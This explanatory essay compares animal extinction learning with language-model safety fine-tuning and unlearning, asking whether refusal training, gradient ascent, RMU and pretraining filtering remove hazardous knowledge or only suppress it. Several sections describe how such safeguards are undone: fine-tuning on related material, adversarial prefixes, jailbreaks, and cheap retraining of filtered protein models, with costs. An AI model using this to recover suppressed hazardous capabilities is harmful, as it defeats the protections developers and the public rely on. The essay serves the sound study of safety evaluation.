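# Does safety fine-tuning suppress learned behaviour or remove it? Tests drawn from extinction research

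## What extinction is, and how language models are fine-tuned for safety

Extinction, in the psychology of learning, is the decline of a learned response when its cue keeps appearing without the outcome it used to predict. A dog that has learned to salivate at a bell will stop if the bell rings often enough without food following. Psychologists have studied extinction since Pavlov, largely because the response often returns without retraining, sometimes at nearly its old strength.

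Safety fine-tuning is further training of a language model, intended to eliminate unwanted behaviour or knowledge. For example, a developer may train a chatbot to decline requests for help with fraud, or try to eliminate its knowledge of dangerous pathogens. We call the unwanted behaviour or knowledge the target, and the model after this training the treated model. A treated model that no longer shows the target may have lost it (removal), or may keep something that makes the target easier to bring back than to learn afresh (suppression). An ordinary safety test, in which someone asks a question and reads the answer, gives the same result in both cases. Researchers on animal learning faced the same problem long before language models existed and developed tests for it, so we start with their experiments on rats.

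### A tone, a shock and a rule for both

An experimenter puts a rat in a chamber, sounds a tone and follows it with a brief shock to the feet. After a few such pairings, the rat freezes at the tone alone. The tone is the cue (or conditioned stimulus), the shock is the outcome (or unconditioned stimulus), and this phase is acquisition. In the next phase, extinction, the experimenter repeatedly sounds the tone without the shock, and the freezing declines until it stops. Carpenter, Pinaire and Hofmann (2019) point out in *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* that exposure therapy for phobias follows much the same plan. The patient repeatedly meets the feared thing, and the feared consequence does not occur.

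The best-known mathematical account of these curves is the rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. It gives each cue one number, V, for how strongly the cue predicts the outcome, and changes that number after every trial:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and it is 0 on trials without the outcome. ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present, which represents what the animal expects. The bracket is therefore a prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the animal expected. The rates α, which depends on how noticeable the cue is, and β, which depends on the outcome, lie between 0 and 1 and determine how much the animal learns from the error on each trial.

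In an example with a tone as the only cue, αβ = 0.3, and λ = 1 when the shock comes. The tone starts at V = 0, so the first pairing adds 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.30. The second adds 0.3 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.21, and each later pairing adds less. Once the shocks stop, each trial removes 30% of the remaining V.

| V after trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone with shock | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
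| Then tone alone | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

In this model, extinction is unlearning, because V does not record how it reached its present value. A tone whose V has fallen to 0.14 has the same effect as one whose V has risen to 0.14. If extinction continues until V is practically 0, the rat is in the same state as a rat that has never heard the tone with a shock. It should show no fear in any setting, and it should need as many pairings to relearn the fear as the other rat would need to learn it.

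Even a small remainder speeds up relearning. One new pairing raises the tone's value from 0.14 to 0.40, whereas an animal with no earlier training would reach only 0.30. Some head start on retraining is therefore compatible with pure unlearning that stopped a little early, and using relearning as evidence of a hidden memory requires ruling out this explanation.

Real animals depart from the prediction in four ways. An extinguished response returns when the context differs from that of extinction (renewal), when time has passed with no further training (spontaneous recovery), and when the outcome has been occurring on its own (reinstatement). Relearning the response also often takes less training than learning it the first time (savings). In *The computational nature of memory modification*, Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017) say the main weakness of the Rescorla–Wagner model is that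 it equates extinction with unlearning, and they treat it as settled that this is wrong.

### What survives extinction

The most influential alternative comes from Mark Bouton, a psychologist at the University of Vermont. Bouton (2002) argued in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* that during extinction the animal learns something new and stores it alongside what it learned before. The tone that meant a shock was coming now also means that no shock is coming, and the animal uses context to settle which meaning applies. Bouton compares the tone to an ambiguous word such as "Fire!", which gets one reaction in a cinema and another in a shooting gallery. Context here includes the chamber, with its smells and lighting, as well as a drug state or the time.

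On this account, what the animal learns first carries over to new places fairly well, whereas what it learns during extinction stays tied to the circumstances in which it learned it. Outside those circumstances, the animal tends to respond to the old meaning. This difference explains renewal, and also spontaneous recovery if a later date counts as a different context. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (2026) still describes a fear memory and an extinction memory that compete.

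Gershman and colleagues turned a related idea into a working model, in which the animal groups its experiences by hidden cause and keeps a separate set of association strengths for each cause. If the shocks stop abruptly, the most likely explanation is that a new cause is at work, so the animal starts a second set for the tone and leaves the first unchanged. At a test, its expectation is the average of the tone's strengths under each cause, weighted by how probable each cause is at that moment. If the tone has a V of 0.83 under the first cause and 0 under the second, and the test chamber makes the two causes equally probable, the expectation is about 0.42. The model also allows for real unlearning, because the old V falls when the animal attributes the extinction trials to the old cause.

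Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, dispute the standard complaint that the 1972 rule makes extinction pure unlearning. They point out that this is true only if the modeller leaves the chamber out of the list of cues, and Rescorla and Wagner had included it. Suppose the rat hears its tone, at V = 0.83, in a new chamber that starts at 0 and is as noticeable as the tone. On the first extinction trial the rat expects 0.83 and gets nothing, so the tone falls to 0.58 and the chamber to −0.25. The chamber is becoming a safety signal. After five trials the tone is at 0.42 and the chamber at −0.41. Because the two nearly cancel, the rat expects almost nothing and learning almost stops, with about half of the original association still there. In a third chamber, with no safety signal to offset the tone, the rat would expect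 0.42.

(One technical assumption carries some weight in this. Paskewitz and colleagues do not let the expectation fall below zero. Without that floor, every quiet minute in the chamber between tones would count as a positive error and wear the safety signal away, after which the tone would resume its decline.)

So the same rule can produce full or half erasure, depending on what the animal counts as a cue. In a 2014 review, Andrew Delamater and Frederick Westbrook defended a mixed view, in which extinction erases part of the original learning and adds new inhibitory learning. Some behavioural evidence also supports erasure. *Different mechanisms of fear extinction dependent on length of time* reports that rats given extinction one to three days after acquisition later showed moderate to strong return of fear on tests of renewal, reinstatement and spontaneous recovery, while rats given extinction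 between ten minutes and an hour after acquisition showed little or none. An absence of return is weaker evidence than a return, since another test might still have brought the fear out, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that extinction never affects the original memory. For neural networks, it is sensible to expect removal to be a matter of degree, and to ask how much of the targeted behaviour is left and under what conditions it appears.

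### How a language model acquires the target, and how developers try to take it away

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, the developer runs the network on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 for a token that had a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for one that had a probability of 0.01. Nobody selects what the model learns in this phase, so it learns private addresses and swindlers'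 methods along with grammar and chemistry.

Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training from the pretrained weights, using a much smaller set of examples that the developer has chosen for a purpose.

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A typical example might pair a request for a letter that would trick a pensioner into revealing her bank details with a short, polite refusal. Training raises the probability of the refusal given that request. In another common form, the developer supplies two answers and training raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. In both forms, the loss depends only on how probable the model makes each answer. Because probabilities sum to one, a more probable refusal leaves less probability for the letter, but the loss can fall without any change in the model's ability to write persuasive letters.

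Unlearning is more ambitious and aims to make a model lose specified knowledge while keeping the rest. Ideally, the model ends up like one that was never trained on the material. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort the methods by their designers' intent. Some designers want to remove the knowledge from the weights, while others accept that it may remain there and only want to keep it out of the answers.

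Gradient ascent is the main method of the first sort. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make a text more probable, and gradient ascent adjusts them to make it less probable. A popular benchmark called TOFU uses invented authors, so that researchers can teach a model facts that exist nowhere else and then try to make it forget some of them. In an example from Ren and colleagues, one sentence to forget is that the author of *Watermelon on the Moon* was born in 1988. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of "1988", but because the loss applies equally to all tokens, it also lowers the probability of "the author of" and "was born in", which the model needs for many other sentences.

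The method's second defect is that it pushes down hardest on a token when the token's probability is already near zero. In gradient ascent, the pressure on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, by contrast, the extinction step is proportional to V, so it shrinks as V approaches zero. Unchecked, gradient ascent wrecks the model. Developers therefore add a second term to the loss that maintains performance on material the model should keep, or they use a variant called negative preference optimization. This variant compares the current probability of the unwanted text with its probability before this training, and eases off once the first is far below the second. Ren and colleagues report a proof that it diverges exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

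Other methods disrupt the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute. The standard example is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). The developer picks a layer and a random direction, then trains the model so that the layer's activity on unwanted material, such as passages about dangerous biology, moves toward a fixed multiple of that direction. A second training term keeps the activity on ordinary material close to what it was. When the model reads a passage about a pathogen, later layers then receive something close to noise instead of a representation of the passage. Researchers commonly score the result on WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, where a model with none of this knowledge would do no better than guessing.

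Ren and colleagues class RMU as a method that aims at suppression and gradient ascent as one that aims at removal, but they argue at length that gradient ascent doesn't achieve removal. One of their arguments needs no experiment. As they read it, the gradient-ascent loss rewards higher error whenever the unwanted material is in the prompt. A network can satisfy that by recognising the material and answering badly, which requires it to retain something about the material. This closely resembles Bouton's second meaning, in which the old cue stays familiar and acquires a new consequence, though Ren and colleagues do not make the comparison.

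Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small add-on. Ren and colleagues note that fine-tuning this way cannot truly erase anything, whatever loss the developer chose, because the base model remains intact.

### Matching the parts

The correspondence in the following table is an inference from the two kinds of procedure. Neither Bouton nor Ren and colleagues propose it.

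| Animal experiment | Language model | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Pretraining, or a fine-tuning run that plants the target | Pretraining teaches everything at once, on no schedule |
| Cue | Prompt | The tone is the same every time; harmful requests vary endlessly |
| Outcome | The text that followed such prompts in training | A shock hurts a rat; a token is only a token |
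| Response | The model's answer | Freezing is a sign of what the rat expects; the answer comes straight from the model's prediction |
| Context | The rest of the input: developer's instructions, language, format | Cue and context arrive in a single string of text |
| Extinction | Safety fine-tuning | No training example presents a prompt followed by nothing |
| Untrained control animal | Comparison model | For knowledge from pretraining, such a model seldom exists |

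The comparison model in the last row never learned the target but is otherwise as similar as possible to the treated model. Some of the mismatches are harmless. For instance, an answer is a more direct readout than freezing, which makes the network easier to study. The row on context is more troublesome, because the tester has to decide whether a request in Portuguese is the old cue in a new context or a new cue, and the theory gives no rule for deciding. The table omits time because delay has no obvious counterpart for a stored network, which doesn't change as time passes.

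The row on extinction affects the rest of the comparison. A rat in extinction hears the tone and then nothing happens. Nobody rewards it for sitting still or for doing anything else. Fine-tuning, by contrast, always pushes a language model in some direction, which differs by method. Gradient ascent is the closest to extinction because it specifies no replacement for the lost answer, although extinction has no equivalent of its runaway pressure. RMU has no good counterpart in conditioning; the closest might be an operation that garbled the rat's hearing of the tone. Refusal training strongly reinforces a specific new answer, as do the kinds of unlearning that teach a model to say "I don't know" or to state plausible falsehoods.

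Counterconditioning, a procedure from conditioning research, looks much more like that. The experimenter pairs the old cue with a new outcome of the opposite kind. For example, a tone that used to precede a shock now precedes sugar water, and the rat stops freezing and goes to the feeder. Therapists have long used the same idea. Bouton traces systematic desensitization, in which patients learn to relax in the presence of what they fear, to counterconditioning experiments.

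### Whether counterconditioned responses return

In rats, training a new response to replace fear generally doesn't prevent the fear from returning any better than extinction does. Holmes, Leung and Westbrook (2016), in *Counterconditioned fear responses exhibit greater renewal than extinguished fear responses*, review earlier work, most of it from Bouton's laboratory, and find each of the main forms of return: the fear comes back when the cue is presented in the chamber where the shocks took place, when some shocks occur without the cue, and when time passes.

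They then asked which treatment better prevents the fear from returning. Pairing the cue with sucrose should make it harder to turn back into a threat, because the cue now draws the rat to the feeder. But sucrose also makes the two phases easier to tell apart, which may help the rat retain what it learned in the first. In their first experiment, rats learned to fear the cue in chamber A. In chamber B, one group then got the cue with sucrose and the other got the cue alone. The sucrose group froze less than the other group in B, but it froze more when returned to A and kept freezing through eight presentations of the cue.

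Holmes and colleagues ran a second experiment to check whether the sucrose had made chamber B so distinctive that going back to A was a bigger change for the counterconditioned group. Every rat had both treatments, on two different cues, and the result was the same. In a third experiment, the test chamber had the same history of sucrose and non-reward as the treatment chamber, so a special association with shock could not explain the difference. The counterconditioned cue again produced less fear than the extinguished one in the treatment chamber and more fear elsewhere, so measuring only in the treatment chamber would have ranked the two treatments in the wrong order.

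Results in people are mixed, and the more encouraging ones are not very strong. Wirz, Houtekamer and colleagues (2026), in *Unravelling the neurocognitive mechanisms underlying counterconditioning in humans*, taught 48 volunteers that pictures from one category, animals or tools, might bring a shock. Half then went through ordinary extinction. The other half went through counterconditioning, in which they could earn fifty cents for reacting quickly to each picture from the threatening category. The next day, the extinction group's pupils widened again at pictures from that category, but the counterconditioning group's did not.

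That is a real difference in the hoped-for direction. But missing data had cut the comparison to 15 people per group, skin conductance showed no such difference, and a reviewer for eLife, which published the study, called the statistics behind this finding the weakest in the paper. Pupils also widen when people expect money, so part of the drop in the counterconditioning group may reflect the end of the rewards, although that group's pupils also reacted less than the extinction group's on the day of the test itself. A later reinstatement test did not bring the fear back in either group, so it could not distinguish them.

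Larger experiments found otherwise. In *Reducing negative stimulus valence does not attenuate the return of fear*, 87 students in one experiment and 90 in another learned to expect a shock after a picture, and some of them then saw the picture together with pleasant film clips. Making the picture less unpleasant did not reduce the return of fear. Keller, Hennings and Dunsmoor reviewed the evidence across species in *Behavioral and neural processes in counterconditioning*. They argue that counterconditioning interferes with the old response without erasing it, and say it is unclear whether it prevents relapse any better than extinction does.

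Teaching a model to refuse in place of giving a harmful answer is therefore no reason to think the harmful answer is gone. The rat data even suggest that a very distinctive replacement could make the new behaviour more dependent on its setting. However, Wirz and colleagues cite earlier work in which counterconditioning resisted renewal better when the subjects had to earn the reward by their own actions. Refusal training by reinforcement learning shares this feature, since the reward depends on what the model itself wrote, but training on ready-made refusals does not. The two methods may therefore differ in how well their effects last. This is a guess based on conditioning research, but a laboratory could test it with a pair of otherwise identical models.

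## Saying what removal would mean and choosing a model to compare with

Suppose a developer wants a language model to lose one harmless fact, that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and later reports success. The developer could mean that the model no longer gives the year when someone asks for it in the usual way, or that no input at all makes the model give it. The third possible meaning, and the only one that amounts to removal, is that the model can regain the year no more easily than a model that never learned it.

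The usual test is easy to run, but a model can pass it when the target is only suppressed. No amount of testing can establish that no input will bring out the target, though that claim would seem strong enough for any safety purpose. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, make this point about jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to get round a model's safeguards. Every jailbreak a tester tries may fail, and another may still work. The claim is also false of models that never learned the target. For example, a competent model that never learned the year of an event can still read it off an encyclopedia entry pasted into the prompt.

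Removal is defined by comparing two models, so a model can meet the definition and still produce the target. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, describe an image generator whose training data contained no copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse but did include personal photographs in which the character appeared. The generator can still draw Mickey Mouse on request. A developer who achieved removal might therefore also want to suppress the output.

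For single facts, Deeb and Roger give removal an exact form. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after the original training and U the unlearning procedure. The fact is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Had the organisation begun in 1949, the model would have learned 1949, and after perfect unlearning its weights should not differ in any predictable way from those of the model that learned 1948. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from the rest of the training data. It is also stricter than safety requires, since a trace that no prompt or training could ever exploit would still count against removal.

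Unlearning, at least by its classical definition, aims at removal. Refusal training aims only to pass the usual test or, at its most ambitious, to hold up against every input. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that produce a model statistically indistinguishable from one retrained without the data. They complain that most researchers in the field test only whether the model fails to answer questions about the target. TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, originally compared the treated model with a retrained one, but several later papers kept the questions and dropped the comparison. Without it, a model that refuses every question looks perfect, although a retrained model would guess and sometimes be right. Yoon and colleagues also class gradient ascent as suppression, whereas Ren and colleagues say it aims at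 removal.

A treated model fails their standard if it does either better or worse than the retrained one. Safety requires only that the treated model have no advantage over the comparison model in producing the unwanted behaviour.

### Why extinction experiments need untrained animals

If a rat freezes at the tone again after extinction and three new pairings with shock, that alone is weak evidence about what survived extinction. At the learning rate in the earlier worked example, a rat with no history of fear would reach a V of 0.66 in three pairings. Shocks also make animals jumpy in general, and a rat that has spent days in test chambers differs from a fresh one in ways unrelated to the tone. Experimenters therefore run a control group with the same handling and chambers and, where possible, the same number of tones and shocks, but never a tone followed by a shock. The difference between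 the groups is the evidence that some of the original learning remains.

Deeb and Roger raise the same problem for networks. If a treated model regains its knowledge after some number of training steps, researchers need a reliable baseline to tell whether that number is small. They have three ways to approximate a comparison model that differs from the treated model only in the target.

### Retraining without the data

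The most direct way to get a comparison model is to delete the target's documents from the training data and train again from scratch. Researchers often call this the "gold standard". It is usually too expensive for today's largest models, and Yoon and colleagues accept substitutes, such as a smaller retrained model, if the researchers state what the substitute fails to capture.

Even with unlimited money for retraining, someone has to decide which documents to leave out. In Bogen and colleagues' example of Spiderman, leaving out every copyrighted image still leaves pictures of people in Halloween costumes, while leaving out spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue would remove far more than Spiderman from what the model learns. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that a developer usually holds only some examples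 of a dangerous behaviour. Leaving those out may change nothing, because the model can learn the same behaviour from the examples that remain. The right reference is a model trained without any instance of the behaviour, but in practice nobody can list them all. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed also end with different weights, so strictly the comparison is with a distribution of retrained models.

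A comparison model also shows whether a test can detect removal. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses retraining to test whether an evaluator can miss a deletion that is exact by construction, and includes a case in which the original and retrained models are barely distinguishable. If a test gives those two models the same score, the treated model's score on that test can't show whether the behaviour was removed.

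### Planting the target

Planting the target by fine-tuning, as TOFU does, takes much less compute. The checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before that fine-tuning never learned the target, so it can serve as the comparison model.

That checkpoint also lacks everything else the fine-tuning taught, such as the format of the questions. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) avoids this problem by repeating the same training sequence with only the facts to be forgotten left out.

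Using planted facts also causes problems. Ren and colleagues warn that part of the drop after unlearning may be catastrophic forgetting, the ordinary loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that unlearning can look more robust on planted facts than on facts from pretraining, the kind developers mostly worry about. If so, the easy return of a planted fact is strong evidence against an unlearning method, but its failure to return is only weak evidence that the method would remove facts from pretraining.

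### Filtering the pretraining data

The remaining way is to keep the target out of pretraining with an automatic filter. The best-known models made this way come from *Deep Ignorance* (2026), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, some on all of the data and some on filtered data. The target was the biology part of WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, which is a proxy for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.

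Their strict filter dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a blocklist. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with higher-quality text. A weaker version used a classifier to restore some of the documents flagged in the final phase, which reduced the share dropped from that phase to 4.96%. The filtered models were trained on slightly more than one pass of the remaining text, so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

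The filtered models scored at chance on a form of the benchmark that does not list the options, and their general abilities did not suffer. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on biology papers related to the benchmark. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores, but it soon undid the added safeguards. When the prompt contained a passage with the answer, however, the filtered models used it and did well.

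Filtering can remove too much or too little, and the two errors bias the comparison in opposite directions. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much, so their models also lack some harmless biology. Such a comparison model may learn the target unusually slowly, which would make a treated model seem to have retained more than it did. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, by contrast, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic filtered out weapons-related text, but accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities lost only a third of its margin above chance. A model like that still knows much of the target, so a treated model compared with it would seem to have retained less than it did.

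Filtering training data more finely removes more of the targeted knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge by dropping either single tokens or whole documents. With token filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion weights) predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth.

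### Fast learning in models that had nothing to remember

Filtering proved easier to undo in a study that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published in October 2026. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) pretrained models to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences, much as a language model learns to predict text. They used five model sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, and filters of different strictness. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives.

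Filtering initially worked as intended. In the largest model, removing viral proteins from the training data lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.124 on average, and barely changed it for non-viral proteins. The drop for viral proteins grew with model size. Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the withheld sequences. Within 1.4 billion tokens, every filtered model predicted viral sequences as well as the unfiltered model of the same size. The largest needed 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, at a cost of 47 to 79 dollars. The two smallest had caught up by the first check, after 500 steps.

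The two studies' findings conflict less than their summaries suggest. Fine-tuning used over a billion tokens for the protein models, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the longer runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost only about $50. Access to data may be the larger difference. Viral protein sequences are mostly public, whereas the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

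The small protein models are more instructive about removal. They had never seen a viral protein, so they had no viral knowledge to recover, yet they caught up with the unfiltered models in 500 steps. If an ordinary model had relearned this fast after unlearning, people would naturally have concluded that the knowledge was still there. The small models probably caught up quickly because much of what they knew about proteins in general also holds for viral ones, and because filtering had opened only a small gap at that size.

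Planted facts can mislead in the same way. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions about the others rose significantly, although the training questions should not have helped with those. The questions evidently share patterns that a model can use. Fast learning therefore proves retention only when the treated model learns faster than the comparison model. Animal researchers call this lead savings.

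### Why refusal training has no natural comparison model

Refusal training is meant to remove mainly a tendency to comply with harmful requests. The comparison model would have to follow instructions well without ever having learned to follow harmful ones. It is hard to say which training documents to leave out to produce such a model, because writing a deceptive letter on request relies on the same habit of following instructions as writing a letter of complaint.

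Triantafillou and colleagues define unlearning only for behaviours that trace back to a specific part of the training data. They give edge detection as an example of what this excludes, since a model may learn it from all sorts of training examples. Compliance seems similar, though they do not discuss it.

Evidence from filtering supports the same conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had pretrained on data from which toxic and otherwise harmful text had been filtered, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but fails for propensities such as toxicity or compliance, which don't depend on such knowledge.

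The model from before refusal training is also unsuitable for the comparison, because it still has everything that removal would take away. Filtering the training data can provide half of what the comparison needs. Rathi and Radford gave refusal training to models that lacked medical knowledge, and these models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. Such a model shows how a model refuses when it knows little about the subject, but it has still learned to comply with requests in general.

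The remaining option is to plant a habit. A researcher could teach a model to do something arbitrary, such as answering questions about an invented town in rhyme, and then train it to refuse those questions. The comparison model would be a copy that received only the refusal training. The result would apply to a narrow, recent habit, which may be much easier to remove than one that developed over the whole of pretraining.

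### Measuring how much comes back

Tests of different kinds need a common scale. The recovery fraction is the share of the lost performance that a test brings back:

recovery fraction = (score after test − treated score) / (original score − treated score)

Feng and colleagues cite a case in which a model answered 64.4% of WMDP's biology questions correctly before unlearning with RMU and 29.9% after it. Fine-tuning on five samples of material outside the unlearning target raised the score to 62.4%. The recovery fraction is (62.4 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9) = 32.5 / 34.5, or about 0.94.

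Published figures with similar names can measure something else. Deeb and Roger's "recovery rate" divides the treated model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, without subtracting the treated model's accuracy before retraining. On four-option questions, a model that only guesses gets 25%, so if the original model scored 64.4%, the guessing model's recovery rate would be 0.39. Their main result, a recovery of 88% of the original accuracy, uses this kind of scale.

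The recovery fraction is unreliable when safety fine-tuning has lowered the score by only a few points, because the denominator is small and chance variation can change the result a lot. A high value also doesn't show that anything was hidden. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's earlier score. If the filtered model is substituted for the treated one, its recovery fraction is 0.63, even though it had no lost ability to recover and had simply become better at the task in general. The unfiltered model improved too, and stayed 0.091 ahead. A recovery fraction should therefore be reported with the comparison model's gain on the same test.

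### Why the tests come in order of help

The tests in the following table range from no training to reteaching the model the whole target. Matching them to the ways extinguished behaviour returns in animals is an inference, and the match is closer in some rows than in others.

| Test | What the model receives | Counterpart in animals |
|---|---|---|
| Changed context | A new wording, language or setting, and no training | Renewal |
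| Delay, unrelated training or disturbance | Changes to the weights that carry nothing about the target | Spontaneous recovery |
| Related material | Training on material close to the target | Reinstatement |
| Relearning | Training on the target itself | Savings |

The more a test teaches the model, the weaker a recovery is as evidence of suppression and the stronger a failure to recover is as evidence of removal. Suppose, using invented figures, that a test which teaches nothing brings the target back in 50% of the models that still hold it and in 2% of those that don't. A recovery then favours suppression by 25 to 1, while a failure favours removal by only about 2 to 1. If full reteaching brings the target back in 99% of the models that hold it and in 80% of the others, a recovery favours suppression by only about 1.2 to 1, while a failure favours removal by 20 to 1.

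It is not always obvious how much new information a test gives the model. Feng and colleagues examined an attack that puts 100 computer-chosen tokens in front of each question and raises an RMU model's accuracy to nearly 55%. They calculate that 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits of information, slightly more than is needed to spell out that many correct answers. They also showed that such a prefix can add information, using a model that had memorised the test to construct one that raised an ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%.

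This doesn't establish that the original attack worked by supplying answers, because the method for designing its prefix used fewer than ten questions. But that method also compared the treated model's internal activity with that of the original model, which knew the material, so some information could have leaked that way. Feng and colleagues recommend that tests add as little information as possible. Running the same prefix on a comparison model would measure how much it added.

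A failure to recover can also mislead, because some training methods are designed to slow later fine-tuning without removing anything. *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, compared treated and retrained models after both had the same further training on the forgotten images. The treated models recovered less than the retrained models on handwritten digits, but more on faces. The result for digits could just as easily reflect difficulty learning as a lack of memory. One check is to train the treated model on something new and unrelated to the target. If it learns this more slowly than the comparison model, its failure to regain the target is poor evidence of removal.

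## Testing in a changed context

Moving a treated model to a new context does not train it. If the target behaviour returns, and the new context does not contain the answer, the model must have kept some of what it had learned. In animals, the return of an extinguished response after a change of context is called renewal.

### Renewal in animals and people

Experimenters name each renewal design with three letters, for the contexts of learning, extinction and test. In ABA, a rat learns to fear a tone in chamber A, goes through extinction in chamber B and then hears the tone again in A. In ABC, the test takes place in a third chamber. In AAB, learning and extinction take place in the same chamber and the test in another. A control group usually stays in one chamber throughout.

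In Mark Bouton and Robert Bolles's classic ABA experiment of 1979, rats learned to fear a cue in one chamber and went through extinction in another. They became afraid of the cue again when they returned to the first chamber. Debora Vansteenwegen and colleagues did much the same with human volunteers in 2005, changing only the lighting of the room between contexts. The volunteers' skin-conductance response to the cue returned when the original lighting was restored. It did not return in a control group that had the same lighting throughout.

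Contexts other than light levels and chambers also work. Carpenter and colleagues list virtual-reality environments and being caffeinated, and experimenters have also used hunger and stress. This variety makes "context" hard to define. A recent experiment with pigeons casts doubt on the usual definition, which is the lasting background against which learning happens.

Peschken, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, let seven pigeons move freely in a cross-shaped arena. Each arm had its own coloured lighting and a large screen showing a landmark. The birds learned to get food by pecking one of two new symbols on small touchscreens near the floor. During learning, the touchscreen's background was white. For extinction, the birds moved to another arm, the background changed colour and pecking no longer brought food. In the test,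 either the bird returned to the original arm or the background turned white again, but not both.

Pecking returned after both changes, but more strongly after the change to the small screen (an average of 14.17 pecks) than after the change to the whole surroundings (7.03). The test began only a minute after extinction and still provided no food, so spontaneous recovery and reinstatement are unlikely explanations.

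In a second experiment the extinction colour appeared only on the screen that started each trial, and the background was white by the time the bird chose. Returning to a fully white screen now brought back almost no pecking. Peschken and colleagues conclude that no stimulus is a context by nature. Animals learn which stimuli to treat as one, and a stimulus that is present at the moment of choice is a better candidate than one that disappears a second earlier. (All the birds did this experiment second, and renewal shrank with repetition. But returning to the original arm still produced some, so the order can't easily explain the whole result.)

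### Why extinction depends on context more than first learning does

Extinction carries over to new places less well than first learning does, possibly because it comes second. When the rat first learns that the tone predicts a shock, nothing contradicts this, and the rat can ignore the chamber. Once the tone comes without the shock, it has two meanings, and the rat has a reason to look for something that tells them apart. Peschken and colleagues describe an attentional theory along these lines, in which animals start to process the context when the cue becomes ambiguous.

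The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives a different explanation, which doesn't require a shift of attention. The cue and the extinction context share the prediction error, as in the earlier example of a tone in a new chamber. If the cue starts at V = 1 and the two are equally noticeable, learning stops with the cue at 0.5 and the context at −0.5, so half of the response returns when the cue appears in any other context.

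The share that survives depends on how noticeable the context is. If α₁ is the learning rate of the cue and α₂ that of the context, the cue keeps

α₂ / (α₁ + α₂)

of its original strength. A context a quarter as noticeable as the cue protects only a fifth of it, and a context that the animal doesn't notice at all protects nothing.

The rule can also distinguish the three designs. Suppose chamber A picked up a little fear of its own during learning, so that the cue ends at 0.9 and the chamber at 0.1. With equal learning rates, extinction and testing then give these values:

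| Design | Cue after extinction | Extinction context | Test context | Response at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| ABC | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| AAB | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

This matches the usual finding that renewal is strongest in ABA and slightly weaker in the other two.

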